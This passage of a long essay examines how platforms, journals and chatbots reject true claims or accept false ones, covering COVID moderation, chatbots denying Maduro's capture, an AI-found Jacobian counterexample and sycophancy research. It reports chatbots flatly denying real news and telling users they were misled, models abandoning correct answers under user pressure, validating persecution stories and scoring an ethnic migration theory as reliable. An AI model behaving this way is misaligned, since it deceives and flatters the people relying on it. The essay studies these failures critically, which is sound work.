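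Official assessments still conflict. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. In June 2025 an expert group advising WHO concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not provided. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026) reports that the White House renewed its case in July 2026 and accused Anthony Fauci, a former chief medical adviser, of promoting a natural origin as a "preferred narrative". That accusation does not settle where the virus came from.

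A platform that still removed any claim that contradicted the authorities would now have to choose which authority to follow. If it followed the White House, it would delete the claim that the virus came from animals, which WHO's advisers think is more likely than a laboratory leak.

### The platforms withdraw

In April 2020 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said that anything contrary to WHO's recommendations would violate the platform's policy. YouTube dropped the last of its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told a US congressional committee that creators whose channels YouTube had closed under those rules would have a chance to return.

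Other platforms had relaxed their moderation earlier. Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 policy in November 2022. Meta (2022) asked the Oversight Board whether it should keep removing false claims now that reliable information was easy to find, and in June 2023 it stopped removing them in most countries. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users.

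The withdrawal removes the risk of deleting a correct claim about COVID-19, but it also lets through clearly false claims that new evidence was not going to support. Meta's list of 80 banned claims included, for example, that COVID-19 does not exist and that vaccines make people magnetic.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The best argument for the platforms is that they had to decide quickly and that most of what they removed was false, and some of it dangerous, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the infection. Meta told the Oversight Board that early information had been sparse and sometimes contradictory, and its own staff could hardly have judged transmission better than WHO did. WHO was also worried about a global shortage of protective equipment. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* describes officials putting on scarce suits to inspect outbreaks. The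 shortage was a good reason to reserve equipment for hospitals, but not to present an open question as fact.

Too little filtering also did harm. In *How Facebook can Flatten the Curve* (2020), Avaaz, a campaign group that wanted stricter moderation, examined 104 pieces of coronavirus misinformation on Facebook and estimated that people had viewed them 117 million times. Of the English-language items that fact-checkers had already debunked, 29% had no clear warning. Avaaz chose the sample, so these figures don't measure how common misinformation was, but they do show that many false claims got through. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* accepts that fast automated filtering might be justified if it does more good than harm overall, but doubts that filters can judge hard cases well.

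Following WHO was therefore a reasonable way to reach a first verdict. Treating its position as the definition of truth was dangerous, because no other evidence could then change the verdict until WHO changed its position. WHO took just over three months to call the evidence for airborne spread emerging and about thirteen months to call aerosols important. Jimenez and colleagues argue that earlier acceptance would have brought better masks and ventilation sooner and saved money spent on disinfecting surfaces and installing plastic screens. Morawska and colleagues believe the delay cost many lives, but admit that nobody can say how many.

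WHO and the governments that followed it were responsible for most of that harm, not the platforms. A government following WHO's guidance would have bought the plastic screens whatever Facebook did. Aerosol scientists could still publish and speak to reporters, and their July letter received worldwide coverage. Some scientists say they were censored for challenging mainstream views on COVID-19, but Clark and colleagues point out that such individual reports are hard to confirm. It is unknown how much the labels on posts about airborne spread changed anyone's behaviour.

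Corrections also spread less efficiently than the original verdicts. WHO never corrected or removed its March 2020 post, even after changing its position, according to an article on the anthropology blog CASTAC. Facebook could in principle have used the same matching software to find every post that carried an outdated warning, but its published updates don't mention such a search. A platform could make this search possible by recording which official statement each verdict relied on and reopening the verdict when that statement changed. It could also use more careful labels, such as "contradicts current WHO advice". That label would have been accurate in March 2020 on a post saying the virus was airborne, and Facebook could have withdrawn it later without having called a correct claim false.

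## Surprising but true: Maduro's capture and a counterexample in algebra

The platforms that moderated pandemic posts could not quickly find out whether the virus spread through the air. Two surprising truths of 2026 were much easier to check, but some AI systems denied each of them. In January US forces captured the president of Venezuela, and the major news sites reported it within hours. In July a mathematician disproved an 87-year-old conjecture in a short social media post that readers could check with arithmetic.

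### "That didn't happen"

Explosions began in Caracas at about 2 a.m. on 3 January 2026, and a few hours later President Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro and flown him out of the country. Shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, a reporter asked four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports their answers. Gemini confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources. Claude first replied that it had no information about this, then searched the web and summarised the morning's news. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or social media misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity, which markets itself as an AI search service, denied the capture in much the same way.

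Claude and Gemini answered correctly because they searched. Their knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training text ends, don't explain it. The free version of ChatGPT had a cutoff of 30 September 2024, and the versions of Claude and Gemini that answered correctly had cutoffs of around January 2025, still about a year before the raid, so none of these models could have learned of it in training.

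The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the earlier error to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching takes time and money, and the services use automatic routing to decide which questions need it. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and passed it to a weaker model. The system apparently treated the claim as too suspicious to deserve much effort, although one search would have confirmed it.

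ChatGPT had good reason to doubt the claim at first, because foreign armies seldom capture presidents and people sometimes ask chatbots questions with false premises. But it wrongly treated the absence of the raid from its training text as evidence against it. Text that ends in September 2024 will not mention a raid in January 2026 whether or not the raid took place, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the absence should not change the probability that the raid happened. Claude's first reply, that it knew of no such event as of its cutoff, was accurate. ChatGPT's reply was a wrongful rejection, and it also told a correctly informed user that someone had probably misled them.

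Chatbots had also failed this way in September 2025. After the American activist Charlie Kirk was killed, several gave false answers and some denied the shooting, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination*. But chatbots that search now answer most questions about the day's news correctly. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a two-week audit in February 2026 in which six chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. The best three were right about 94% to 96% of the time.

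The same audit tested for the opposite error, accepting false claims, by adding one false detail to some of the questions. The four leading models in this test had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but with the false details added, accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5. A chatbot that accepted every premise would have done well on WIRED's question but badly on these.

### Trusting what the search finds

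When the chatbots in the Stanford audit found the right page, they almost always gave the right answer. Of their 1,497 errors, 39% came from failing to find anything relevant and 33% from using a page about something similar. In one case, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave the more widely repeated figure of 10% to 12%, and answered 10%.

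Searching therefore means trusting the pages a model finds instead of the model itself, and some pages about Maduro's capture were wrong. The day after the raid, msinformationtech's *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026) described WIRED's test as an experiment with a "fabricated news event" and called ChatGPT's denial factually correct. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* also called the capture a "fabricated scenario". A chatbot that relied on either page would again have denied a real event, and would have had a source for the denial.

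Models cannot easily filter out such pages, because a true report of a surprising event and an invented one look alike to a model whose training data ends before the event. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), four models read single news passages and judged whether each was fabricated. They flagged 98% of the fabricated articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 articles are fake. A filter with those rates would remove 49 of the fakes along with more than 430 genuine articles, so roughly 90% of what it removed would be true. Without such a filter, the models made the opposite error and based their forecasts on the fabricated event.

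Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has looked at how chatbots' answers change when a better web page appears. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about the claims they were checking, just before publishing their own articles. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Most involved accepting something false, such as taking an AI-generated picture of a window on a Ryanair flight for a real photograph. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, two of the few cases where a chatbot rejected something true. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked and mostly investigates claims that look doubtful, so these counts do not show which kind of error is more common.

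Once the fact checks were online, every system that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer, but two Gemini models still said that a fake picture of the Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. The improved answers, which often cited Full Fact, repeated human fact-checkers' verdicts. The chatbots would presumably have repeated mistaken verdicts just as readily, as Facebook's matching software did when it spread fact-checkers' errors during the pandemic.

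OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the ordinary apps. Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But by then Full Fact had probably published its articles, so the retest is weak evidence of what the website would have shown people earlier.

### A counterexample anyone can check

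The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. With one number, the map 2x + 3 is reversible, because subtracting 3 and halving recovers x, but x² is not, because it sends both 1 and −1 to 1.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes space around each point. For a map of one number, it is the slope, which is always 2 for the first map but varies for the second. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse it. Such a determinant guarantees that the map sends neighbouring points to different places, but it was not known whether distant points could still land in the same place.

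Ludwig Kraus stated a two-dimensional version of the Jacobian conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that well-known mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, announced proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. Given this history, a mathematician who saw another announcement on social media was right to expect a mistake.

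On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X that the conjecture was false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that he had found the counterexample with the model Claude Fable 5 during the football World Cup final. The map takes three numbers, x, y and z, and gives three back:

first = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

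second = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Take the point (0, 0, −1/4). Because x and y are both zero, everything disappears except the z in the first line, so the map sends this point to (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy is −1/2, and 4 + 3xy is also −1/2. Substituting these values gives:

first = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

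second = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

third = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The remaining step is to check that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which is tedious by hand but quick with a computer algebra program. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

Finding the map was far harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Tao (2026) calculates that a determinant of this kind could have as many as 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which have to vanish.

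Someone who distrusts the algebra can test the determinant at random points instead. It is a polynomial of degree at most 18. By a standard theorem, if it were not always −2, a point with whole-number coordinates drawn at random from 1 to 1,800 would give −2 with a probability of at most 1 in 100, and ten such points would all give −2 with a probability of at most 1 in 10²⁰. Suppose a reader starts with odds of a million to one against a social media post having disproved a famous conjecture. Ten successful tests would move those odds to a hundred trillion to one in favour. The poster's reputation and experts' opinions affect only the starting odds, which hardly matter here.

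According to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, one mathematician produced an infinite family of counterexamples the day after the result appeared, and another had explained the geometry by 23 July. Some observers still waited for an institution to approve the result. In *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, a 20 July article on a Chinese financial news site, 李 called the conjecture officially unsolved because the result had no preprint or peer review, but also reported that several people had confirmed both halves of the result by calculation.

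### The cat on the keyboard

Max Woolf of the blog minimaxir (2026) gave the counterexample to 14 models from different developers, without web search. In the message, a user who thought they had found a counterexample listed the formula, the determinant and three points that the map sends to the same point. Seven models confirmed it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5. Five rejected it, arguing that the determinant was not constant. One ran out of space before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed the counterexample was already known and asked for more information, similar to the research assistants that present open questions as settled.

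Woolf then told the same models that a cat had jumped on the keyboard and the formula had appeared. The verdicts were broadly similar. Most models that had accepted the result from a person accepted it again, and GLM 5.2, which had rejected it the first time, seems to have accepted it. Nemotron 3 Ultra still called the determinant wrong. The less credible source made little difference, but the story is so absurd that a model could easily infer that the user had copied the formula from somewhere.

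The five rejections are harder to interpret. Those models must have made algebraic mistakes, since the determinant is −2, and the mistakes all favoured the conjecture. Like Mahoney's referees, they may have found fault because they expected to, or they may be weak at algebra, as several were small or fast models. Even a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, usually missed the best-supported answer to Zeevi and colleagues' laboratory puzzles when familiar biology pointed to a different one.

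The seven acceptances are ambiguous too, because chatbots also praise amateur theories that are wrong. Woolf asked each model once per story and did not include a false counterexample for comparison. An easy way to make one is to add x³ − x to the second formula. The three points still land in the same place, because x is 0, 1 or −1 at each of them and x³ − x is then zero. But the determinant is no longer constant, and at (1, 0, 0) it is −8. Showing each model both versions would distinguish those that check the algebra, which would accept only the original, from those that agree with the user, which would accept both.

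A model also has good reason to keep giving weight to expert opinion when its own checks are unreliable. If it wrongly approves one in 100 false counterexamples, a successful check multiplies the odds that a claim is true by at most 100, so a claim that started at a million to one against is still about ten thousand to one against. GPT-5.6 Sol was sensible to advise the cat's owner to seek careful independent verification.

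### A proof that a computer has checked

Few mathematical results fit in a social media post, but a counterexample can, because it needs only one object that breaks a rule. A proof has to cover every case and may run to a hundred pages. In August 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed that the most celebrated AI results so far had mostly been counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*.

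Readers of long proofs often have to rely on reputation. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he assumes a new proof is wrong until he is convinced, but that he gave up on fully understanding some famous ones and had to trust the authors and other readers. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), posting about a new paper on the Jacobian conjecture, praised one of its human authors and trusted the paper over an AI-generated one of the same length. Relying on reputation is reasonable when nobody has time to check either paper, but it works against unknown authors who are right.

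A proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that mechanically verifies every step of a formally written proof. It removes the need for most of that trust, and in October 2026 one helped overturn a widely held assumption in computer science, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of answers for n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so each extra variable multiplies the work by at least a constant factor.

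The reasons for believing the hypothesis were largely sociological. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints notes that Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, wrote roughly two years earlier. He calls the hypothesis "widely believed" and gives as one reason that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, though he admits this is not mathematical evidence. AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October, along with two similar assumptions about other problems. A fourth of his favourites, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, so he was right on one of the four. Four cases are too few to estimate how often such beliefs fail, especially since they include only beliefs that somebody managed to settle.

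OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT takes roughly 2 to the power of n × (log log n / √log n) steps, leaving out a constant. The fraction in brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then there was a Lean proof, a separate paper from Anthropic and two simpler proofs by other researchers. Henry Yuen, who in 2016 had proved a weaker form of another theorem that OpenAI's model has now proved, was more explicit about his reasons. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that proof is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version, even though he has yet to digest it.

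A checker verifies the statement typed into it, which may differ from the one in the paper, so a person still has to compare the two. Szeider did this for the 3-SAT result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement expresses the intended claim correctly, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. The accepted view was wrong in theory, but the result doesn't affect programmers who rely on 3-SAT being slow in practice.

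Gatekeepers would still decide what deserves attention. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), Fortnow expected proof checkers to free referees to judge whether a theorem merits publication. A referee can no longer reject an unknown author's verified proof as incorrect, but could still call the theorem dull.

### Claims with nothing to calculate

Most disputed claims in medicine, history and social science have no such check. In 1984 a reader of Warren and Marshall's paper could have confirmed their percentages by calculation, but showing that bacteria cause ulcers took clinical trials. Nobody can work out from first principles whether a laboratory released the coronavirus. In such cases a system has to weigh testimony, and a witness's record is a legitimate part of the evidence.

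Software can still check parts of these claims by recomputing a percentage, rerunning an analysis or looking up a quotation. A failed check is a good reason to doubt a claim, but passing them all may prove little. Eddy Palmer's study of stomach bacteria would have passed any check of its arithmetic, because the error came from the stain he used.

Success in mathematics could make chatbots more misleading on other subjects. Someone who has watched a model verify a counterexample may expect the same reliability on questions about diet or war, where the model instead weighs sources and repeated opinion. An answer could guard against this by stating whether it rests on a calculation, a machine-checked proof, a search of named pages, or nothing more recent than the training text. On the morning of 3 January, ChatGPT could have told its users that it had not searched and that its information was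 15 months old.

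## Wrong claims that pass: a journal without peer review and chatbots that praise amateur theories

A gatekeeper can avoid rejecting correct claims by rejecting very little. *Medical Hypotheses*, a journal founded by the physiologist David Horrobin in 1975, tried something close to this for 35 years. Horrobin thought peer review excludes radical ideas because reviewers tend to dislike anything outside the mainstream, so he let the editor choose papers, with only occasional advice from others. The editor required a paper to be readable and somewhat biologically plausible, but did not judge whether it was true.

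### The AIDS papers

The policy ended after a dispute about AIDS. In July 2009 the journal published a paper by Peter Duesberg, a Berkeley biologist who had argued for more than twenty years that HIV does not cause AIDS. Corbyn (2010), in *Unclear outlook for radical journal as HIV/Aids deniers evoke outrage*, reports that the paper found "as yet no proof that HIV causes Aids" and called the virus's death toll of millions unconfirmed. By then, drugs that suppress HIV had been cutting deaths from AIDS for more than a decade, which is hard to explain if the virus is harmless.

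Duesberg was replying to a 2008 article in which Harvard researchers estimated that South Africa's government, which doubted the role of HIV, had caused more than 300,000 deaths by delaying antiretroviral drugs. The journal that published the article rejected his reply. According to AIDSTruth, a site that campaigns against AIDS denial, *Medical Hypotheses* accepted it two days after he submitted it there.

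Prominent AIDS researchers complained to the publisher, Elsevier, which withdrew the paper. It also withdrew one by Marco Ruggiero, who had argued that the Italian health ministry behaved as if it did not believe HIV was the sole cause of AIDS. *The Lancet*, another Elsevier journal, then arranged a review of both papers, and all five anonymous reviewers rejected them, according to AIDSTruth's *Elsevier issues ultimatum to Medical Hypotheses editor* (2010). Elsevier told the editor, Bruce Charlton, to introduce peer review or resign. He refused to do either, and Elsevier dismissed him in May 2010, according to Fearn's *Editor sacked as journal introduces peer review* (2010). At least eight of the 19 editorial board members resigned in protest. A new editor brought in outside reviewers.

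Peer review did not keep Duesberg's argument out of print for long. *Paper denying HIV–AIDS link secures publication* (Corbyn, 2012) describes how a toned-down version passed review at an Italian anatomy journal, where one of the two reviewers was the editor-in-chief. Duesberg had already tried more than four other journals, and trying again improved his chances, as in the earlier example of five independent journals.

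Other peer-reviewed journals made similar mistakes. *Frontiers in Public Health* accepted an article questioning the link between HIV and AIDS in 2014. After complaints, the journal relabelled it as opinion and added critical commentaries, but eventually retracted it (*Retraction*, 2019). Ten years after adopting peer review, *Medical Hypotheses* published *Facemasks in the COVID-19 era* (2020), which claimed that evidence for masks was lacking and that their harms were established. The publisher retracted it after an editorial committee found that it misquoted and selectively cited other papers.

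### What the open door produced

In a defence of the journal, Charlton (2010) names three papers that he thinks had an impact. One described a woman with severe Alzheimer's disease who still recognised tunes, and he believes it helped revive interest in music and brain disease. Another proposed combining two compounds from cannabis as a painkiller. The third, a 2005 letter by Eric Altschuler, suggested that survivors of the 1918 flu might still be immune to it. Researchers later found such survivors, used their cells to make an antiserum that protected mice, and published the work in *Nature*.

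The flu letter is the best of these examples because an experiment confirmed its prediction. But none of the three contradicts specialists as directly as Wegener or Marshall did, and an ordinary journal might have printed them. Charlton also chose them from 35 years of papers, which included one suggesting that heeled shoes cause schizophrenia. A fair count would take every paper from a given period and check how many were supported by later evidence, but nobody seems to have done this.

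Charlton also points out that the journal's impact factor rose from about 0.6 to 1.4 while he was editor. William Bains, a board member, told Akst in *Q&A* that this rise showed the journal was useful to science. It shows that other researchers cited the papers more, but people also cite papers to disagree with them. By 2023, under peer review, the impact factor was 2.1, so it isn't evidence that the old system was better.

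Charlton argued that he could have excluded Duesberg only if he had been completely certain that Duesberg was completely wrong. An editor who applied that rule could hardly reject anything. His better argument was that publication exposes a bad idea to criticism. He expected scientists either to ignore the paper, as they had ignored Linus Pauling's claims for vitamin C, or to refute it. The economist Robin Hanson, who had published in the journal, makes a related point in *RIP Medical Hypotheses*. Part of Duesberg's paper compared the Harvard estimate with official South African death statistics. One of the estimate's authors had replied that those statistics were unreliable and cited other sources, which is the kind of dispute scientists can settle with data.

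This defence works well when the only readers are specialists. But a government had already acted on the idea that HIV was harmless, and patients could not be expected to know that this journal, unlike others in the same medical database, had no reviewers. Max Essex, who led the Harvard study, told Corbyn that Duesberg's campaign had persuaded some people to avoid treatment. The deaths that researchers estimated in 2008 came before the 2009 paper, so it cannot have caused them, and no one has counted any deaths that followed it. Still, the earlier deaths show how much harm a wrongly accepted claim can do when people act on it.

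### Why chatbots praise amateur theories

People with amateur theories can also get praise from chatbots, which tend to agree with their users, a fault known as sycophancy. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) attributes it to training that rewards user satisfaction, because people often prefer agreement to correction. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7%, they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. The paper also describes experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to return to the chatbots that gave them.

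Severe cases seem to be rare in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. In some of the worst, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or grand spiritual identities with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so training on those ratings could make the problem worse.

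A model can be both sycophantic and too deferential to common opinion, because sycophancy is a response to the person asking and the deference comes from the training text. Suppose a theory has a 2% chance of being right, and its author tells a chatbot that it is certainly true. The author's confidence should hardly change the odds, because people who are wrong about their theories are usually just as confident as people who are right. If a sycophantic model gives that confidence a likelihood ratio of 20, it raises the probability to 29%. When an editor asks the same model about the theory, the model may count the experts' rejection twice, as in the earlier example, and lower the probability to 0.2%. The author is then told that the theory is promising, even though the same model has described it to the editor as hopeless.

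The obvious remedy is to ask again without revealing whose theory it is. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, warns that far more people have wrongly believed they made a discovery with AI than have made one. It reports how new sessions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the scientific validity of three posts that the forum had rejected. The ratings were mostly low. Gemini called the mathematical basis of the first post "critically flawed", and Claude rated the third low to moderate and closer to amateur philosophy than science. The second, a plan for building human-level AI, did better, though Claude accepted its individual parts but found no justification for the conclusion.

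These results suggest that the kinds of model that flatter users can also judge a theory sensibly when nobody presses them to agree. But the author chose the three posts quickly, and moderators had already rejected all of them, so a model that gave every unconventional theory a low mark would have done equally well. A better test would mix such posts with unconventional theories that later proved correct, and present each one both as the user's own work and as a stranger's.

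No controlled study from 2026 seems to have tested whether models go along with wrong amateur theories. The nearest is *BrokenMath* (2025), which asked models to prove false theorems. All eleven models went along with them at least some of the time. Stronger models were generally less sycophantic (the correlation was −0.68), but DeepSeek-V3.1, which ranked fifth in ability, was the most sycophantic. A model has much less to object to in a vague theory of consciousness than in a theorem that can be shown to be false.

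### One false theory, many scores

A model can also endorse a wrong claim without pressure from the user. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement started from accepted biology, in which animals help close relatives because they share genes. It then extended this to whole ethnic groups and concluded that migration erodes an evolutionary benefit. That step fails because members of an ethnic group are not all close relatives, and they differ genetically from each other about as much as they do from people in other groups.

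The models were instructed to act as impartial evaluators, ignore politics and reply only with a number. Every model gave high marks to a statement of basic natural selection and marks near zero to the claim that children inherit the muscle their parents built through exercise. In late November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast gave the ethnic theory an average of 74.8, and Grok 4 Fast gave it 70. Versions of these two that reasoned before answering gave it averages of 50 to 54. All the other models, including two older versions of Grok, gave it between 15 and 45.

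Those scores came from the interfaces that programmers use, known as APIs. The websites that ordinary users visit often gave different ones:

| Model | Date | Average through the API | Average on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | February 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | November 2025 | 34.7 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 15.0 | 35.7 |
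| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 25.0 | refused all 15 times |

Verdicts also changed without notice. Around the end of October, Grok's website gave the ethnic theory scores from 10 to 92. Within two weeks, the scores had settled between 70 and 75, while the API's average stayed at 24.8. The researchers call this a silent patch and note that Elon Musk had shared a post about changes to Grok's instructions. xAI may instead have begun sending website users to a Fast model, since the new scores match those the Fast models gave through the API later that month. Either way, users had no way to know that the verdict had changed or why.

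Scarso and colleagues interpret the website's low February average as a breakdown, because Grok returned 0 with no explanation in 13 of 15 runs and about 40 in the other two. The missing explanation is weak evidence of a breakdown, since Grok had been instructed not to give one, but in one run it answered 40 and then 0, which does suggest instability. They also consider refusing to score the statement the most defensible response, and regret that newer models no longer refuse. But a low score with reasons would be more useful to someone who had found the theory online and wanted to know what was wrong with it.

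The study covers only one false theory and no correct unconventional one, so it shows that the Fast models were too lenient here, but not whether the stricter models were judging accurately or simply marking down anything far from consensus. It also shows that testing a model through its API may reveal little about what the public sees. Collins and colleagues, whose custom chatbots presented fringe physics as mainstream, add that any developer who can remove bad material from a model's answers can also insert it.

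### Whether some dissent harms research

Some philosophers argue that bad dissent can damage research itself, as well as the people who act on it. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner made this case in 2015 about climate science, where researchers had to spend time answering a stream of poor objections and became wary of stating their conclusions firmly. They proposed four conditions that together are enough to make dissent harmful:

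1. Wrongly rejecting the accepted view would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research violates the field's established standards.
3. It tolerates greater risks to the public in order to reduce risks to producers, such as the cost of unnecessary regulation.
4. Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply that nobody can apply such criteria reliably. Scientists disagree about what their standards require and which risks are fair, so someone who already thinks the dissenters are wrong will easily conclude that the dissenters meet the criteria. Attempts to single out harmful dissent could also deter useful critics and give the public a reason to distrust the consensus.

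The dispute over airborne COVID-19 supports part of this reply. In 2020, many infection-control specialists thought the evidence for airborne spread fell short of their field's standards, so the second condition alone would have counted against the aerosol scientists, who were right. The third would have cleared them, because they wanted more protection for the public. But that condition fits Duesberg's paper badly, since the obvious producers, the drug companies, stood to gain from treating HIV. Together, the four conditions therefore protect a correct dissenter but fail to identify one of the most dangerous wrong claims. An AI system would also have trouble applying them, because it would learn a field's standards mostly from text by people who accept the prevailing view.

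The statistician Andrew Gelman opposes censorship, but in *Selection bias in junk science* he points out that a university department that invites an HIV denialist to speak has chosen that person over many others with odd ideas, often because the person is good at getting publicity. He suggests asking why a particular unsupported claim deserves more attention than whatever appeared last week on viXra, an online archive that accepts papers with little screening. An AI assistant faces the same choice when it decides which fringe theory to mention, and a theory's fame is a poor reason to pick it.

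### When papers cost almost nothing to write

There are more amateur theories now that a chatbot can write the paper. A commenter on Gelman's post notes that viXra has opened a separate site for papers written with AI. Chatbots' praise may also encourage people to write more of them. One reader of the LessWrong post described getting no reply from any expert and deciding to write a paper for peer review, because reviewers would have to make an honest attempt to evaluate the idea.

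If most of the additional papers are wrong, they lower the base rate of correct claims, which makes a strict filter more attractive. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 claims were correct, and the lenient filter passed 12 of them along with 49 wrong ones. Suppose AI adds 3,000 wrong claims and no correct ones. The lenient filter then passes the same 12 correct claims and 199 wrong ones, so the correct share of what it passes falls from 20% to under 6%. Switching to the strict filter would now prevent 159 wrongful acceptances instead of 39, and would still add only 6 wrongful rejections. An editor who considers a wrongful rejection ten times as bad as a wrongful acceptance should have kept the lenient filter before, but should now switch. That switch lowers a correct claim's chance of acceptance from 60% to 30%, even though the claim itself is unchanged.

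In October 2025 arXiv, a leading site for preprints, announced that its computer science section would no longer take review and position papers unless a journal or conference had accepted them. Position papers argue for a point of view, so an author who writes one to challenge a field's assumptions must now persuade the field's reviewers before posting it there. The rule also misses most AI-generated papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates that computer science has almost six times as many AI-generated papers of other kinds as AI-generated reviews.

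Machine-made work can be correct, as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and the 3-SAT algorithm described earlier show. Nobody appears to have measured whether the share of sound submissions has fallen, or whether human reviewers have become stricter in response. AI reviewers tend to score papers too high, so they could let many weak papers through, and editors might then raise their thresholds for everyone.

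## What developers and governments tell models about expert consensus

An editor sets a threshold for one journal, but a company that builds a language model can set one for everyone who uses it by writing rules for how the model should treat expert opinion and training it to follow them. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such rules. Google publishes the instructions it gives to the people who rate its search results, and in 2025 the US government adopted rules for the models it buys.

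### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The section on honesty asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should also "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". The constitution describes giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice" and a violation of its honesty rules.

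A model that followed this rule would still agree with health agencies most of the time, because their positions are usually strong evidence. But it could not treat an agency's position as true by definition, as Facebook did when it moderated pandemic posts. Askell and colleagues also guard against accepting speculative ideas too easily by asking Claude to engage with them critically and not to offer "empty validation".

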